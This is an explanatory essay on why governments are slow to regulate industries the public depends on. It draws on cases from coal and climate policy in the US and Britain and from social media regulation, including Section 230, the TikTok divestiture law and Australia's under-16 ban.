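The owner of a coal plant could close it early, but switching to a cleaner source is harder to justify once the plant is built. Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs $70 per megawatt-hour, of which $40 repays the cost of construction and $30 pays for fuel and staff, while a cleaner source costs $50. Before construction, the cleaner source is cheaper even without a carbon price. Afterwards, the construction money is already spent, so the utility compares $30 with $50 and keeps burning coal unless the carbon price exceeds $22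 a tonne. Closing early would also leave debts with no income from the plant to repay them, which gives the owner and its lenders a strong reason to lobby against it.

*Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) argues that the high capital costs and long lifetimes of carbon infrastructure make it especially prone to lock-in. Seto and colleagues estimated that fossil fuels still provided roughly 80% of the energy delivered worldwide at the time.

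Unruh offered a narrative and did not measure lock-in separately from the inaction it was meant to explain. But he made only the weak claim that lock-in could delay the replacement of fossil fuels, not prevent it, just as whale oil eventually gave way to gas and then electric light. Even a delay does lasting damage with carbon dioxide, because much of it stays in the air for centuries, so this is not the gradual, reversible kind of harm for which Parson thought catching up late was good enough.

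### The American climate bill of 2009

The American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman-Markey after its sponsors, came closer than any other bill to capping US emissions. It would have made companies hold tradable permits for their emissions, and aimed to cut the national total to 17% below the 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below it by 2050. The House passed it 219 to 212 in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

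In *Carbon Geography*, Cragg, Zhou and colleagues used the House vote to test whether members were protecting districts that depended on fossil fuels. They mapped where power plants, factories, vehicles and buildings burned fuel in 2002 and calculated each district's emissions per person. The average was 3.9 tons of carbon in districts whose members voted for the bill and 7.1 tons in districts whose members voted against it. The researchers then controlled for average income and for how conservative each member was, based on all their recorded votes. Doubling a district's emissions per person reduced the chance of a yes vote by 15 percentage points, while moving one standard deviation towards the conservative end of the scale reduced it by 60 points.

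Members were more likely to vote no if industry produced a larger share of their district's carbon emissions, but the share from power stations had no clear effect. Cragg and colleagues suggest that utilities expected to pass the cost on to their customers, as carmakers had done with the cost of seat belts.

High-carbon districts might differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with carbon. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis for the March 2010 vote on health care, where emissions should have made no difference. They found no statistically significant link and took this as reassurance, but the estimated effect was imprecise and more than half as large as for the climate vote. High emissions may therefore have partly reflected something else, such as rural distrust of the federal government. Once the researchers had allowed for income, emissions also had a clear effect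 on only one of three energy votes in 2007.

Treating ideology as a separate cause could also produce the opposite error, understating the influence of dependence. As with the tobacco votes that Wright analysed, a member's ideology may itself reflect years of representing a mining or oil district.

*Who Governs Climate Change* (2025) comes closer to identifying a cause. It counts individual businesses and finds that members were less likely to support the bill if their districts had more carbon-intensive firms, and more likely to support it if their districts had more clean-technology firms. To rule out coincidence, it uses the boom in drilling for shale gas and oil, which added carbon-intensive firms to some districts because of their geology, regardless of their politics. Conservative members responded most strongly to local business, though organised public opinion could reduce the effect.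 This is good evidence that local economic interests changed some votes, although the bill still passed the House.

### What the lobbyists bought

Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all US lobbying expenditure in 2009 and 2010, according to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*. Some of them supported it. *Enemy of My Enemy* reports that BP promoted the bill while ExxonMobil denied the threat of climate change. The aluminium company Alcoa had long favoured climate policy, but its rival Noranda threatened to move to Mexico if the bill became law.

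Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, examined what the lobbying money achieved. They first had to work out which companies expected to gain from the bill, so they used a prediction market in which people bet on whether it would become law. If a company's shares fell by 1% whenever the odds of passage rose by ten percentage points, investors presumably thought the law would reduce the company's value by about 10%. Meng and Rode then matched these estimates with lobbying records.

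Companies spent more on lobbying when they had more to gain or lose from the Waxman–Markey bill. The expected winners spent more in total than the expected losers, but the losers' spending was more effective. According to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, lobbying lowered the bill's chances of passing from 55% to 42%. Meng and Rode valued the 13-point difference at $60 billion in expected climate damage.

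The 13-point fall in the bill's odds attributed to lobbying is an estimate from a game-theoretic model, which put the bill's chances at 55% if no company had lobbied. As McMahon notes in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*, the data cover only listed companies, which accounted for about 86% of the spending, and the researchers could not rule out the effects of other events. Senator Edward Kennedy's death left the Democrats without the 60 votes they needed to overcome a filibuster, President Obama put health care first, and the country was recovering from a severe recession. Even if the estimate is right, the bill would have had only slightly better than even odds without lobbying.

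Companies were fighting over surprisingly small losses. Meng estimated separately that the bill would have reduced the value of listed US firms by $150 billion, or about 1%. If a 13-point drop in the bill's chances meant $60 billion in climate damage, its certain defeat meant about $460 billion. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because the $150 billion excludes unlisted firms and households, but they fit Olson's argument about concentrated interests.

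### Coal and carbon prices around the world

A single American bill can't show whether dependence has the same effect elsewhere. In *The Political Economy of Carbon Pricing* (2016), Dolphin, Pollitt and Newbery compared countries, US states and Canadian provinces from 1990 to 2012. They calculated an effective carbon price for each, averaged over all its emissions, including those it did not tax. For example, a tax of $20 a tonne on 40% of emissions gives an effective price of $8 a tonne.

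Places that relied more on coal for electricity were less likely to price carbon, as were those with large industrial sectors. Across 138 jurisdictions, Dolphin and colleagues found that an increase in coal's share of electricity from 25% to 75% was associated with an effective carbon price $2 a tonne lower. That was a large difference at the time, when most places had no carbon price and the average was 65 cents. Well-run democratic institutions did not seem to affect the price level, though democracies were more likely to have a carbon price. Whether a left-wing party was in power made no clear difference, unlike in the United States.

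The analysis of price levels follows each place over time, so it isn't distorted by permanent differences such as geography. But cause and effect could run both ways, since a carbon price makes coal less profitable and so reduces its share. Driscoll (2021), in *Drivers of Carbon Price Adoption in Wealthy Democracies*, also finds that rich democracies adopt carbon prices more readily when they use less fossil energy. Driscoll treats energy use as a sign of how powerful fossil fuel companies are. Yet a country that burns a lot of fuel also has many drivers and factory workers who could lose from a carbon price, and we can't tell from the correlation whether the companies or these people kept the government from adopting one.

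Some countries priced carbon despite depending heavily on fossil fuels. Poland got more than 90% of its electricity from coal when it joined the European Union in 2004, and it had to accept an EU carbon market that it had little part in designing. South Korea opened a carbon market in 2015 and China opened a national one in 2021, both while coal was their largest source of electricity. Norway, a major oil exporter, has taxed emissions from its offshore platforms since 1991. This was fairly easy because nearly all its electricity comes from hydropower and the tax does not apply to oil burned abroad.

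These cases show that dependence on fossil fuels often weakens carbon pricing but does not prevent it. All but one of the trading schemes that Dolphin and colleagues studied began by giving companies nearly all their permits free. Some electricity companies profited by charging customers for the value of these free permits. Waxman-Markey's sponsors similarly proposed giving away about 85% of the permits at first. Free permits can still reduce emissions if there are few enough of them. They also make polluters less hostile, so a government may have to choose between a lenient scheme and none.

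### Allies in both parties

Changing the government often fails to change climate policy, partly because polluters have allies on both the left and the right. The political scientist Matto Mildenberger calls this "double representation" in his book *Carbon Captured*. Unions in heavy industry ask left-wing parties to protect jobs, while business associations ask right-wing parties to hold down costs. *Labor, Business, and the Political Barriers to Climate Action* (Chicago Policy Review, 2021) explains that climate policy also divides its potential supporters. Teachers have little to fear from a carbon tax but coal miners have a lot, so the labour movement can't easily campaign for one.

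American politics in the 1990s fits this description closely. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto climate conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the economy or exempt developing countries. Coal miners' unions and employers both opposed such a treaty. By 2009 most Democrats supported limits on emissions, but 44 House Democrats still voted against the Waxman-Markey climate bill, many of them from districts that relied on coal or heavy industry.

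Workers object to climate policy for more than financial reasons. Political Science Now's *When the Green Transition Climate Policy Fuels Backlash* describes research on workers in carbon-heavy jobs after 2016. The research found little sign that their wages or job security were worsening faster than other people's, but the workers felt that society had come to look down on them. A government that fully compensated them for lost wages might therefore still face their opposition.

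### Which assets survive

In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, Colgan, Green and Hale explain why these positions might change. One group of property owners holds "climate-forcing" assets, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, which lose value if governments cut emissions. The other holds "climate-vulnerable" assets, such as beach houses and fisheries, which lose value if governments do not. People's jobs and skills count as assets too. Each group lobbies for policies that protect what it owns, and richer owners have more influence.

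This creates a feedback loop in which either restricting emissions or doing nothing can entrench itself. If a government begins to restrict emissions, oil fields lose value, their owners have less money and influence, and the next restriction is easier to pass. If it does nothing, warming damages coastal property and weakens its owners, who have reason to support restrictions. When an owner might lose everything, compromise is hard, and Colgan and colleagues call the conflict existential. Bełchatów, for example, is a Polish city of about 60,000 people with an "on" button as its logo. Its coal mine and power plants employ 8,000 people and generate a fifth of the country's electricity.

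The second group has been slow to organise. In 2017 institutional investors with $22 trillion in assets asked governments to support the Paris climate agreement, and in 2018 California crab fishermen sued thirty fossil fuel companies. But many owners of coastal property in Florida and Louisiana vote for politicians who oppose climate rules. This may be rational, because closing all of a state's coal plants would do little to protect its beaches when the damage depends on global emissions. The plants' owners, however, would feel the effect at once. Homeowners can also hope for subsidised insurance and sea walls.

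In her later book *Existential Politics*, Green adds a third group, the owners of green assets such as solar farms and battery factories. They have a direct commercial interest in climate policy, but she considers them too few and too weak to match the fossil fuel companies. She therefore wants governments to create more green asset owners.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

If commercial success protects cigarettes and coal politically, it should also protect solar panels. A government could subsidise clean technology until many companies, workers and mayors depended on it, and they would then defend the policy against a later government that opposed it. The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 was the largest test of this idea.

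The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50, with no Republican support. It offered tax credits to buyers of electric cars and rooftop solar panels, to producers of clean electricity and to factories that made batteries, panels and turbines. It relied on subsidies partly because Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from coal-producing West Virginia, held a deciding vote. He had already rejected a plan to penalise utilities that were slow to switch to clean power. The act's main direct charge on greenhouse gases was a fee on methane leaks from oil and gas operations.

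Much of the investment went to places with cheap land and few unions, and by some counts around 80% of it went to Republican districts. Eighteen House Republicans asked their leader in August 2024 not to repeal all the energy credits, and 21 signed a similar letter in March 2025. In July 2025 the House still voted 218 to 214 to pass President Trump's tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which cut the credits severely. Only two Republicans voted no, so at least 19 of the 21 signatories voted for the bill, which would have failed if two of them had voted against it.

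The credits for electric cars ended that September, and the credits for home solar panels ended in December. New wind and solar farms could qualify only if construction began by July 2026 or they were running by the end of 2027. Congress postponed the methane fee to 2034. But nuclear plants, geothermal plants and large batteries kept their credits into the 2030s, and most factories kept theirs for several years. Congress also extended the biofuel credit, which corn farmers wanted, and made a carbon capture credit more generous, which benefited oil companies.

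Olson's theory predicts roughly this result. Car buyers, who are numerous and scattered, lost their credit within three months, while the owners of factories and nuclear plants, who are few and organised, kept most of what they had. Local dependence also helped a little. Senators from Iowa, which gets more than half its electricity from wind, helped to remove a proposed new tax on wind and solar projects from the bill and to secure a longer deadline for starting construction.

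Clean technology's success may even have made the credits a better target. The law put no limit on how many people could claim them, so their cost to the treasury rose with their popularity, whereas cigarette sales bring in tax revenue. Repealing or shortening the credits was worth about half a trillion dollars over ten years to a party that wanted to pay for tax cuts.

Three years was also a short time to build up dependence, and many of the new factories were unfinished or had only been announced. Older clean industries have done better. In 2010 oil refiners financed a ballot measure to suspend California's climate law, and clean-technology investors helped pay for the campaign that defeated it by 62% to 38%. In 2025 the Texas Senate passed several bills to restrict wind and solar power, but landowners and business groups objected, and the bills died in the House. The Texas wind industry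 was defending its freedom to build, however, and the state has no cap on carbon emissions, so an industry can become strong enough to protect itself without making politicians more willing to restrict its competitors.

### Repeal of the endangerment finding

In December 2009 the EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Under the Clean Air Act, that finding obliged the agency to regulate emissions from new cars, and the finding became the legal basis for most federal climate rules. In February 2026 the EPA revoked the finding and abolished all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Several states and environmental groups sued.

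The Supreme Court's 2000 tobacco ruling has affected this dispute from the beginning. In 2003 the EPA cited the ruling's reasoning about economic importance when it refused to regulate greenhouse gases. The Court rejected the comparison with tobacco 5–4 in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), noting that limits on car exhaust would not lead to a ban on cars. But in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) a more conservative Court relied on the tobacco case to limit the agency's power over electricity generation. The EPA made much the same argument in 2026, saying that a decision of this size belonged to Congress.

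Waxman-Markey would have settled the question by giving the agency explicit instructions. Meng makes this point about earlier power plant rules, which the first Trump administration found easier to dismantle because Congress had never voted for them. An industry that defeats one bill can therefore weaken climate rules for many years.

It is harder to say whether dependence caused the repeal. Coal's share of American electricity fell from about 45% in 2009 to less than 20% in 2025, so by that measure the country became less dependent on fossil fuels as its rules weakened. But over the same period its oil output more than doubled, and it became the world's largest producer. Party politics explains the timing better. A Democratic administration issued the finding in its first year, and a Republican one revoked it soon after completing its first year in office. This is consistent with the large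 effect of ideology in the vote on Waxman-Markey. But most of the big oil- and gas-producing states are Republican, so the party's principles and its economic interests favor the same policy.

### Britain's exit from coal

Britain opened the world's first public coal-fired power station in 1882 and closed its last one on 30 September 2024. In 2012 coal still supplied about 40% of the country's electricity, more than any other fuel.

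| Step | Year | Coal's share of electricity that year |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Change Act sets binding national targets | 2008 | 32% |
| Extra carbon tax on power stations begins | 2013 | 36% |
| Tax rises to £18 a tonne; ministers promise to end coal power by 2025 | 2015 | 22% |
| Ministers bring the deadline forward to October 2024 | 2021 | 2% |
| Last station closes | 2024 | Under 1% |

The deadline fits the idea that governments wait for dependence to fall, since only one station was left to close when it arrived. The tax fits less well, because ministers introduced it when coal was still one of the country's two main sources of electricity. At £18 a tonne, it added about £16 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal and £7 to one from gas. That £9 difference was enough to put many coal stations out of business when electricity sold for around £40. Coal's share fell from 22% in 2015 to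 9% in 2016, though the tax was not the only cause. EU limits on other pollutants had already forced several old stations to close.

Other kinds of dependence had fallen long before. Coal mining employed more than a million people in 1920, fewer than 200,000 when the miners went on strike against pit closures in 1984, and a few thousand by 2013. Most of the coal that power stations burned in 2013 was imported. Governments had closed the mines because they lost money, and the Conservatives also wanted to break the miners' union. By 2013 neither big party had many coal miners to answer to, so double representation had largely disappeared. The Climate Change Act had passed its final House of Commons vote by 463 to 3.

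Britain also had a good substitute for coal in gas power stations that stood idle much of the time, so it could burn less coal without building anything new. The carbon tax raised about £1 billion a year at its peak, which gave the Treasury a reason to support it. Strict rules came after the jobs had gone and a substitute was in place, but before the country had stopped relying on coal for electricity. This agrees with Dolphin and colleagues' conclusion that carbon pricing becomes easier once other policies or cheaper fuels have begun to clean up the power supply.

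Petrol is a useful comparison because the governments, the science and the climate targets were the same. From 2011 to 2025 no chancellor raised fuel duty, and in 2022 the government cut it by five pence a litre. More than three-quarters of households have a car, and for most of that time few could have replaced it cheaply with an electric one. Finnegan's (2018) study of petrol taxes in rich democracies between 1978 and 2013 supports the idea that politicians can raise a tax more easily when fewer people use the product, even if they face a close election. Britain tightened its regulation of cars in 2024 by requiring manufacturers to sell a rising share of electric ones, and by then batteries cost about 90% less than in 2010.

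## Social media, 1996 to 2026: light rules, mass use and a late turn

Social media companies have few employees for their size, and no treasury relies on them for revenue as China's relies on cigarettes, but billions of people use their products every day. Those users help protect the companies from regulation, much as British drivers have kept fuel duty down since 2011 although very few of them work in the oil industry. Democracies regulated the companies little for most of the 2000s and 2010s. The European Union, Britain and Australia have since passed strict laws, while the US Congress has passed only narrow ones.

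### A liability shield older than the platforms

In 1991 a US federal court ruled that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for an alleged libel in one of its forums, because it did not check what appeared there. Four years later a New York court ruled that its rival Prodigy could be liable for an alleged libel, because Prodigy did remove offensive posts. A company that tried to keep its forums clean therefore took a greater legal risk than one that did nothing. Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, responded with what became Section 230, an amendment to the Communications Decency Act of 1996, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian US think tank.

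Section 230 shields websites from most liability for what their users post. If someone on a social network falsely accuses a neighbour of theft, the neighbour can sue the writer of the post but not the network. If the network deletes the post, the writer generally can't sue the network either. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains that the shield does not cover material a company has developed itself, or conduct unrelated to other people's posts. But courts have read the law broadly and used it to dismiss many kinds of lawsuit.

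The sponsors of Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, wanted the young internet industry to grow and police itself. American officials had treated genetically modified crops in much the same way a few years earlier. Dependence on the internet can't explain why Congress passed the law, because only about one American adult in seven used the internet in 1995, and Google, Facebook and YouTube did not yet exist.

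### Why Section 230 survived

By its thirtieth anniversary, in February 2026, Section 230 protected some of the world's most valuable companies. Donald Trump and Joe Biden have both called for its repeal, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026) describes a hearing that March on whether to change it. Congress has made one significant exception, in 2018, when it removed the law's protection from sites that knowingly help sex traffickers. The Senate passed that change by 97 votes to 2.

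The economy's dependence on online platforms has come up as a reason for caution about narrowing their legal protections. In 2023 the Supreme Court considered whether Section 230 covers the videos that YouTube recommends. Justice Brett Kavanaugh raised warnings that narrowing the law could crash the digital economy, and suggested that Congress was better placed to weigh them. The Court then resolved the case without interpreting Section 230. In the tobacco ruling of 2000, judges had also treated an industry's size as a reason to leave the matter to Congress.

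Congress has other reasons to hesitate to repeal the law. Many Democrats think the platforms remove too little harmful material and many Republicans think they remove too much, so the law's critics can't agree on a replacement. Civil liberties groups fear that without the law, websites would delete anything controversial to avoid lawsuits. Lim (2026), a law professor, expects repeal to expose platforms to much more litigation. Small forums would find that harder to afford than Meta would. Meta told Congress in 2021 that it would accept some changes to the law. Dependence probably helped the law survive, but the parties' disagreement would have made repeal difficult even if the platforms had stayed small.

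### Users as a political force

At the end of 2024 Meta had about 74,000 employees and more than 3.3 billion daily users, or roughly 45,000 users per employee. Hardly any legislator's district outside the West Coast depends on platform jobs the way a district can depend on a coal mine or a cigarette factory. Advertisers have more at stake, especially small businesses that find most of their customers through one app.

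Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, report that internet firms spent $50 million on lobbying in the United States in 2017, three times as much as in 2009. Facebook's own spending rose from about $200,000 in 2009 to about $24 million for Meta in 2024. These are modest sums for such large companies. In 2017 the whole internet sector spent about a seventh of what companies spent each year lobbying on the Waxman-Markey climate bill.

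Culpepper and Thelen think politicians defer to the biggest platforms mainly because they expect users to be angry if a rule takes away something convenient. They call this "platform power". People both depend on and love a successful platform, whereas they only depended on US Steel and only love Lego. The companies can also mobilise their users. Uber, for example, put a button in its app that let passengers object to a proposed rule. In early 2018, after a long national argument about false stories in the 2016 election, 56% of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, but only 39% wanted the government to do it.

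This power has limits, because users can come to distrust a product they still use. Culpepper and Thelen predict that a platform that loses its users' trust will lose regulatory fights, even if its share price and market share hold. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from the big internet companies. Europeans were outraged, and the European Parliament strengthened a privacy law it was already drafting. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. In a poll soon afterwards, 56% of Americans named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least. Google came second, with 5%. California, Facebook's home state, took a week to turn a draft privacy bill into law.

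These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, and Culpepper and Thelen admit that the subject is too new for systematic tests. A test would require measuring trust before the vote rather than inferring it from the result. Culpepper and Thelen also doubt that users stay angry for long. They considered courts and competition authorities, which do not answer to users, a more lasting threat. An early example was India's telecoms regulator, which rejected Facebook's free but limited internet service in 2016 despite a $45 million publicity campaign.

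Heavy use is also poor evidence of approval. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much money they would want to give up TikTok for four weeks. If everyone else stayed on it, the students wanted about $59 on average. But they would have paid about $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave it together. Someone who leaves alone loses touch with friends, and a rule that covers everybody prevents that. Phil Myers had made a similar argument about clean cars in 1970.

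### The TikTok law

TikTok is a useful test of platform power because most of Congress already agreed that the app was dangerous. They feared that its Chinese owner, ByteDance, would hand over Americans' data or promote propaganda if the Chinese government told it to. In March 2023 Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, said that banning the app could "literally lose every voter under 35, forever".

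Congress still passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban. In March 2024, just before a House committee voted on the bill, TikTok urged its users to phone their representatives, and calls flooded congressional offices. The committee voted 50 to 0 for the bill, and some members said the campaign had shown how much influence the app had. Vadum (2025) records that large bipartisan majorities passed the bill and that President Biden signed it on 24 April 2024. The law gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell.

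The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline. The Court said TikTok was a "source of community" for more than 170 million Americans (Bomboy, 2025, *Supreme Court allows TikTok ban to go into effect*), but it deferred to Congress on national security.

Political will then weakened when it was time to enforce the ban. Biden, with a day left in office, decided not to enforce it, and Tech Policy Press (2025) reported that various lawmakers wanted to keep the app available. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, had voted for the law but now asked for more time to avoid disrupting "the lives and livelihoods of millions of Americans". Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020. By March 2024 he said that many young people would "go crazy without it", and in December, after winning the election, he said he had a warm spot in his heart for the app because of his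 support among young people.

On his first day back in office, Trump suspended enforcement for 75 days. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. He then issued four more orders. The last paused enforcement for another 120 days, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty*. The sale closed on 22 January 2026, a year late. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, together own 45% of the new American company. SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026) reports that ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the legal limit of 20%, and that TikTok serves 200 million people and 7.5 million businesses in the United States.

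So users did not stop Congress from passing the law, but they probably helped to delay it. This fits the idea of platform power well, because officials of both parties gave the users as a reason. They had other reasons too. Trump wanted a deal with China, whose government had to approve the sale, and he had changed his mind soon after meeting Jeff Yass, a large Republican donor whose firm held a stake in ByteDance. Trump said they had not discussed TikTok. The law was also easier to pass than most rules on social media would be, because it hurt a foreign owner, helped TikTok's American rivals, and would let users keep the app if it was sold.

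India went further, although TikTok had a similar number of users there, about 200 million. Its government banned the app in June 2020, after a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers. Many users moved to Instagram and YouTube, which soon offered the same kind of short video. These good substitutes made the loss bearable, and they might have done the same in the United States.

### How good is the evidence of harm?

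Rates of depression and self-harm among teenagers, especially girls, rose in the United States and several other countries from the early 2010s, as smartphones and social media spread. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that these technologies were the main cause. Critics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers respond that the shared timing is weak evidence of cause, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online.

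Surveys find only a weak connection between adolescents' use of digital technology and their well-being. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski examined data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that this use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being. However, that figure covers all screen use, not just social media, and an average can hide serious harm to a minority.

Better evidence comes from natural and deliberate experiments. Facebook opened to American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, so Luca Braghieri and colleagues could compare students with and without access. Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about a fifth as much as losing a job typically does. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid adults to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, and the participants became slightly happier. Neither study involved young teenagers or the apps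 they use most now.

Official reviews have drawn different conclusions from the evidence. In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, advised that nobody could yet call social media safe enough for children. Seven months later a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that existing research did not show that social media changed adolescents' health across the population. The two statements are compatible because Murthy wanted proof of safety, while the committee was looking for proof of harm. The companies and doctors at the 1925 conference on leaded petrol had disagreed over which kind of proof to require.

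The platforms hold much of the data that could settle whether social media harms users' mental health. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research in which many teenage girls who disliked their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. According to court filings by school districts suing Meta, the company stopped a research project in 2020 after participants who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Meta says the study was flawed.

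Uncertainty is therefore a reasonable explanation for the lack of age limits before about 2021, but a poor one for the delay in dealing with other harms. Nobody disputes that adults use platforms to find and sexually exploit children, yet Section 230 has blocked many of the victims' lawsuits. According to *HR 117* (2026), an analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law helped to create the modern internet but also protected platforms in cases that shock the conscience.

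### Europe and Australia

The EU passed its Digital Services Act in 2022. It keeps a weaker version of the American shield, under which a platform is liable for illegal posts only if it knows of them and fails to act. But it also requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and bans advertising that targets children using their personal data. The strictest duties have applied since August 2023 to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, so a platform's success brings stricter rules. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, though the first, against X in December 2025, was only €120 million.

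In November 2024, Australia passed a simpler law, which requires the main platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Parliament passed it within days of its introduction, and a poll that month found that 77% of Australians supported it. The law took effect in December 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million.

Age limits appeal to politicians partly because the people they exclude can't vote. Culpepper and Thelen point out that a platform can use its customers against politicians only where those customers are also the politicians' voters. An age limit takes the product away from children but not from their parents, much as Britain's generational tobacco ban doesn't affect today's adult smokers.

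The ban's first results are modest. The share of Australian under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March, according to data from the country's online safety regulator reported in Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The share who used social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most children who had accounts before the ban had kept them or opened new ones, which the regulator blamed on the platforms' weak age checks. The regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and the government planned to double the maximum fine. Holt (2026) notes in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that children's use of AI chatbots did not change significantly, so they do not seem to have switched from social media to chatbots.

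An independent study found even less change. Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia questioned 408 adolescents before the ban and again three months after it began, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). More than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. About two-thirds had encountered an age check, but often the app had only asked how old they were. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but did not fall among 12- and 13-year-olds.

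Three months is a short time, and a rule of this kind may work mainly by stopping younger children from starting. Australian ministers compare it to the minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Nobody yet knows whether the rule has improved anyone's mental health, so it is too early to measure Australia's regulatory lag. By June 2026, Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Turkey were already moving towards similar laws.

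### Congress and the duty of care

American lawmakers have written many bills to protect children online. The most ambitious, the Kids Online Safety Act, would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

In June 2026, the House voted 267 to 117 to pass its own package, the KIDS Act, which left out the duty of care (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the stricter version in August (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). When its sponsor asked the full Senate to pass it without a vote, Senator Rand Paul objected, and members of each chamber treated the duty of care as non-negotiable (Roll Call, 2026, *Houchin looks to push kids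 social media ban in lame duck*). The table shows how far the main bills had got by mid-November 2026.

| Bill | Main effect | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Platforms must remove intimate images posted without consent | Law since May 2025 |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Duty of care towards minors | Approved by a Senate committee |
| KIDS Act | Child safety rules without that duty | Passed by the House |
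| DEFIANCE Act | Victims of AI-made intimate images can sue | Passed by the Senate |
| Houchin's first bill | Under-16 ban, later reduced to parental consent for using data | Approved by a House committee |
| Hawley and Durbin's bill | More victims of child abuse can sue platforms | Added to a draft of the Senate's defence bill |

In *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, Mollenkamp (2026) reports that supporters of the legislation saw the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, as their best chance before the session ended.

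Industry influence is one explanation for the deadlock. In December 2024, while the House was holding up the Senate's bill, Meta announced a $10 billion data centre in Louisiana, the home state of both the Speaker and the House majority leader. This fits de Figueiredo and Raiha's argument that firms place jobs where powerful legislators will notice them. But Louisiana also offered tax breaks, gas and cheap land, and the Speaker had already objected to the bill on free-speech grounds.

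That objection is more than a cover for business interests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that often criticises large technology companies, opposes even the weaker House package. In *The House Passed The KIDS Act—The Senate Should Reject It*, McKinney (2026) writes for the group that the package is an attempt to control Americans' browsing and private messages. Checking that users are over 16 usually means checking adults too. US courts have blocked several state laws on these grounds, under constitutional speech protections stronger than those in Australia or Europe.

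### The 2026 verdicts

While Congress argued, two juries found against the companies. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a case about harm to children. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their products as a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). On 26 March Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had a meeting in the Senate majority leader's office. What was discussed is not public.

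Her lawyers avoided Section 230 by suing over the apps' design instead of the posts on them. They argued that features such as endless scrolling kept her using the apps and damaged her health. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July.

The appeals court may reject the distinction between design and content. An endless feed of dull posts would not keep users awake, so the harm arguably depends on what other users wrote, which Section 230 covers. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) warned Meta's critics not to celebrate, although the publication calls Meta a terrible company.

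The $6 million award equals roughly 20 minutes of Meta's revenue, which was about $164 billion in 2024. But the Los Angeles trial was a test for thousands of similar pending cases, and the tobacco companies settled with the states in 1998 when they faced a comparable mass of claims. The verdicts also support Culpepper and Thelen's prediction about courts. Most jurors presumably use social media themselves, but unlike elected officials, they do not risk losing the votes of people who like it.

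### Why national rules diverged

Australia, Britain and the EU countries have no social media company comparable to Meta or Google, and all of them acted before the US Congress did. The owners' nationality may explain this, because a government that restricts a foreign company puts fewer of its own jobs, shareholders and campaign donors at risk. Differences in knowledge can't explain it, because every government had the same research. Users' dependence can't either, because Australians and Europeans rely on these apps about as much as Americans do.

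Several cases do not fit this pattern. Canada has no large platform either, but its main bill on online harms lapsed in January 2025. China is home to Tencent, the world's largest video game company, but in 2021 it limited children to about three hours of online games a week. Its leaders do not face elections, so they had less reason to fear annoying players or parents. California fits least well. It has more platform jobs than anywhere else in the world, but it passed a privacy law in 2018, rules on app design for children in 2022 and rules on addictive feeds in 2024. Courts have delayed parts of the 2022 and 2024 rules, but legislators were still willing to regulate the state's largest companies.

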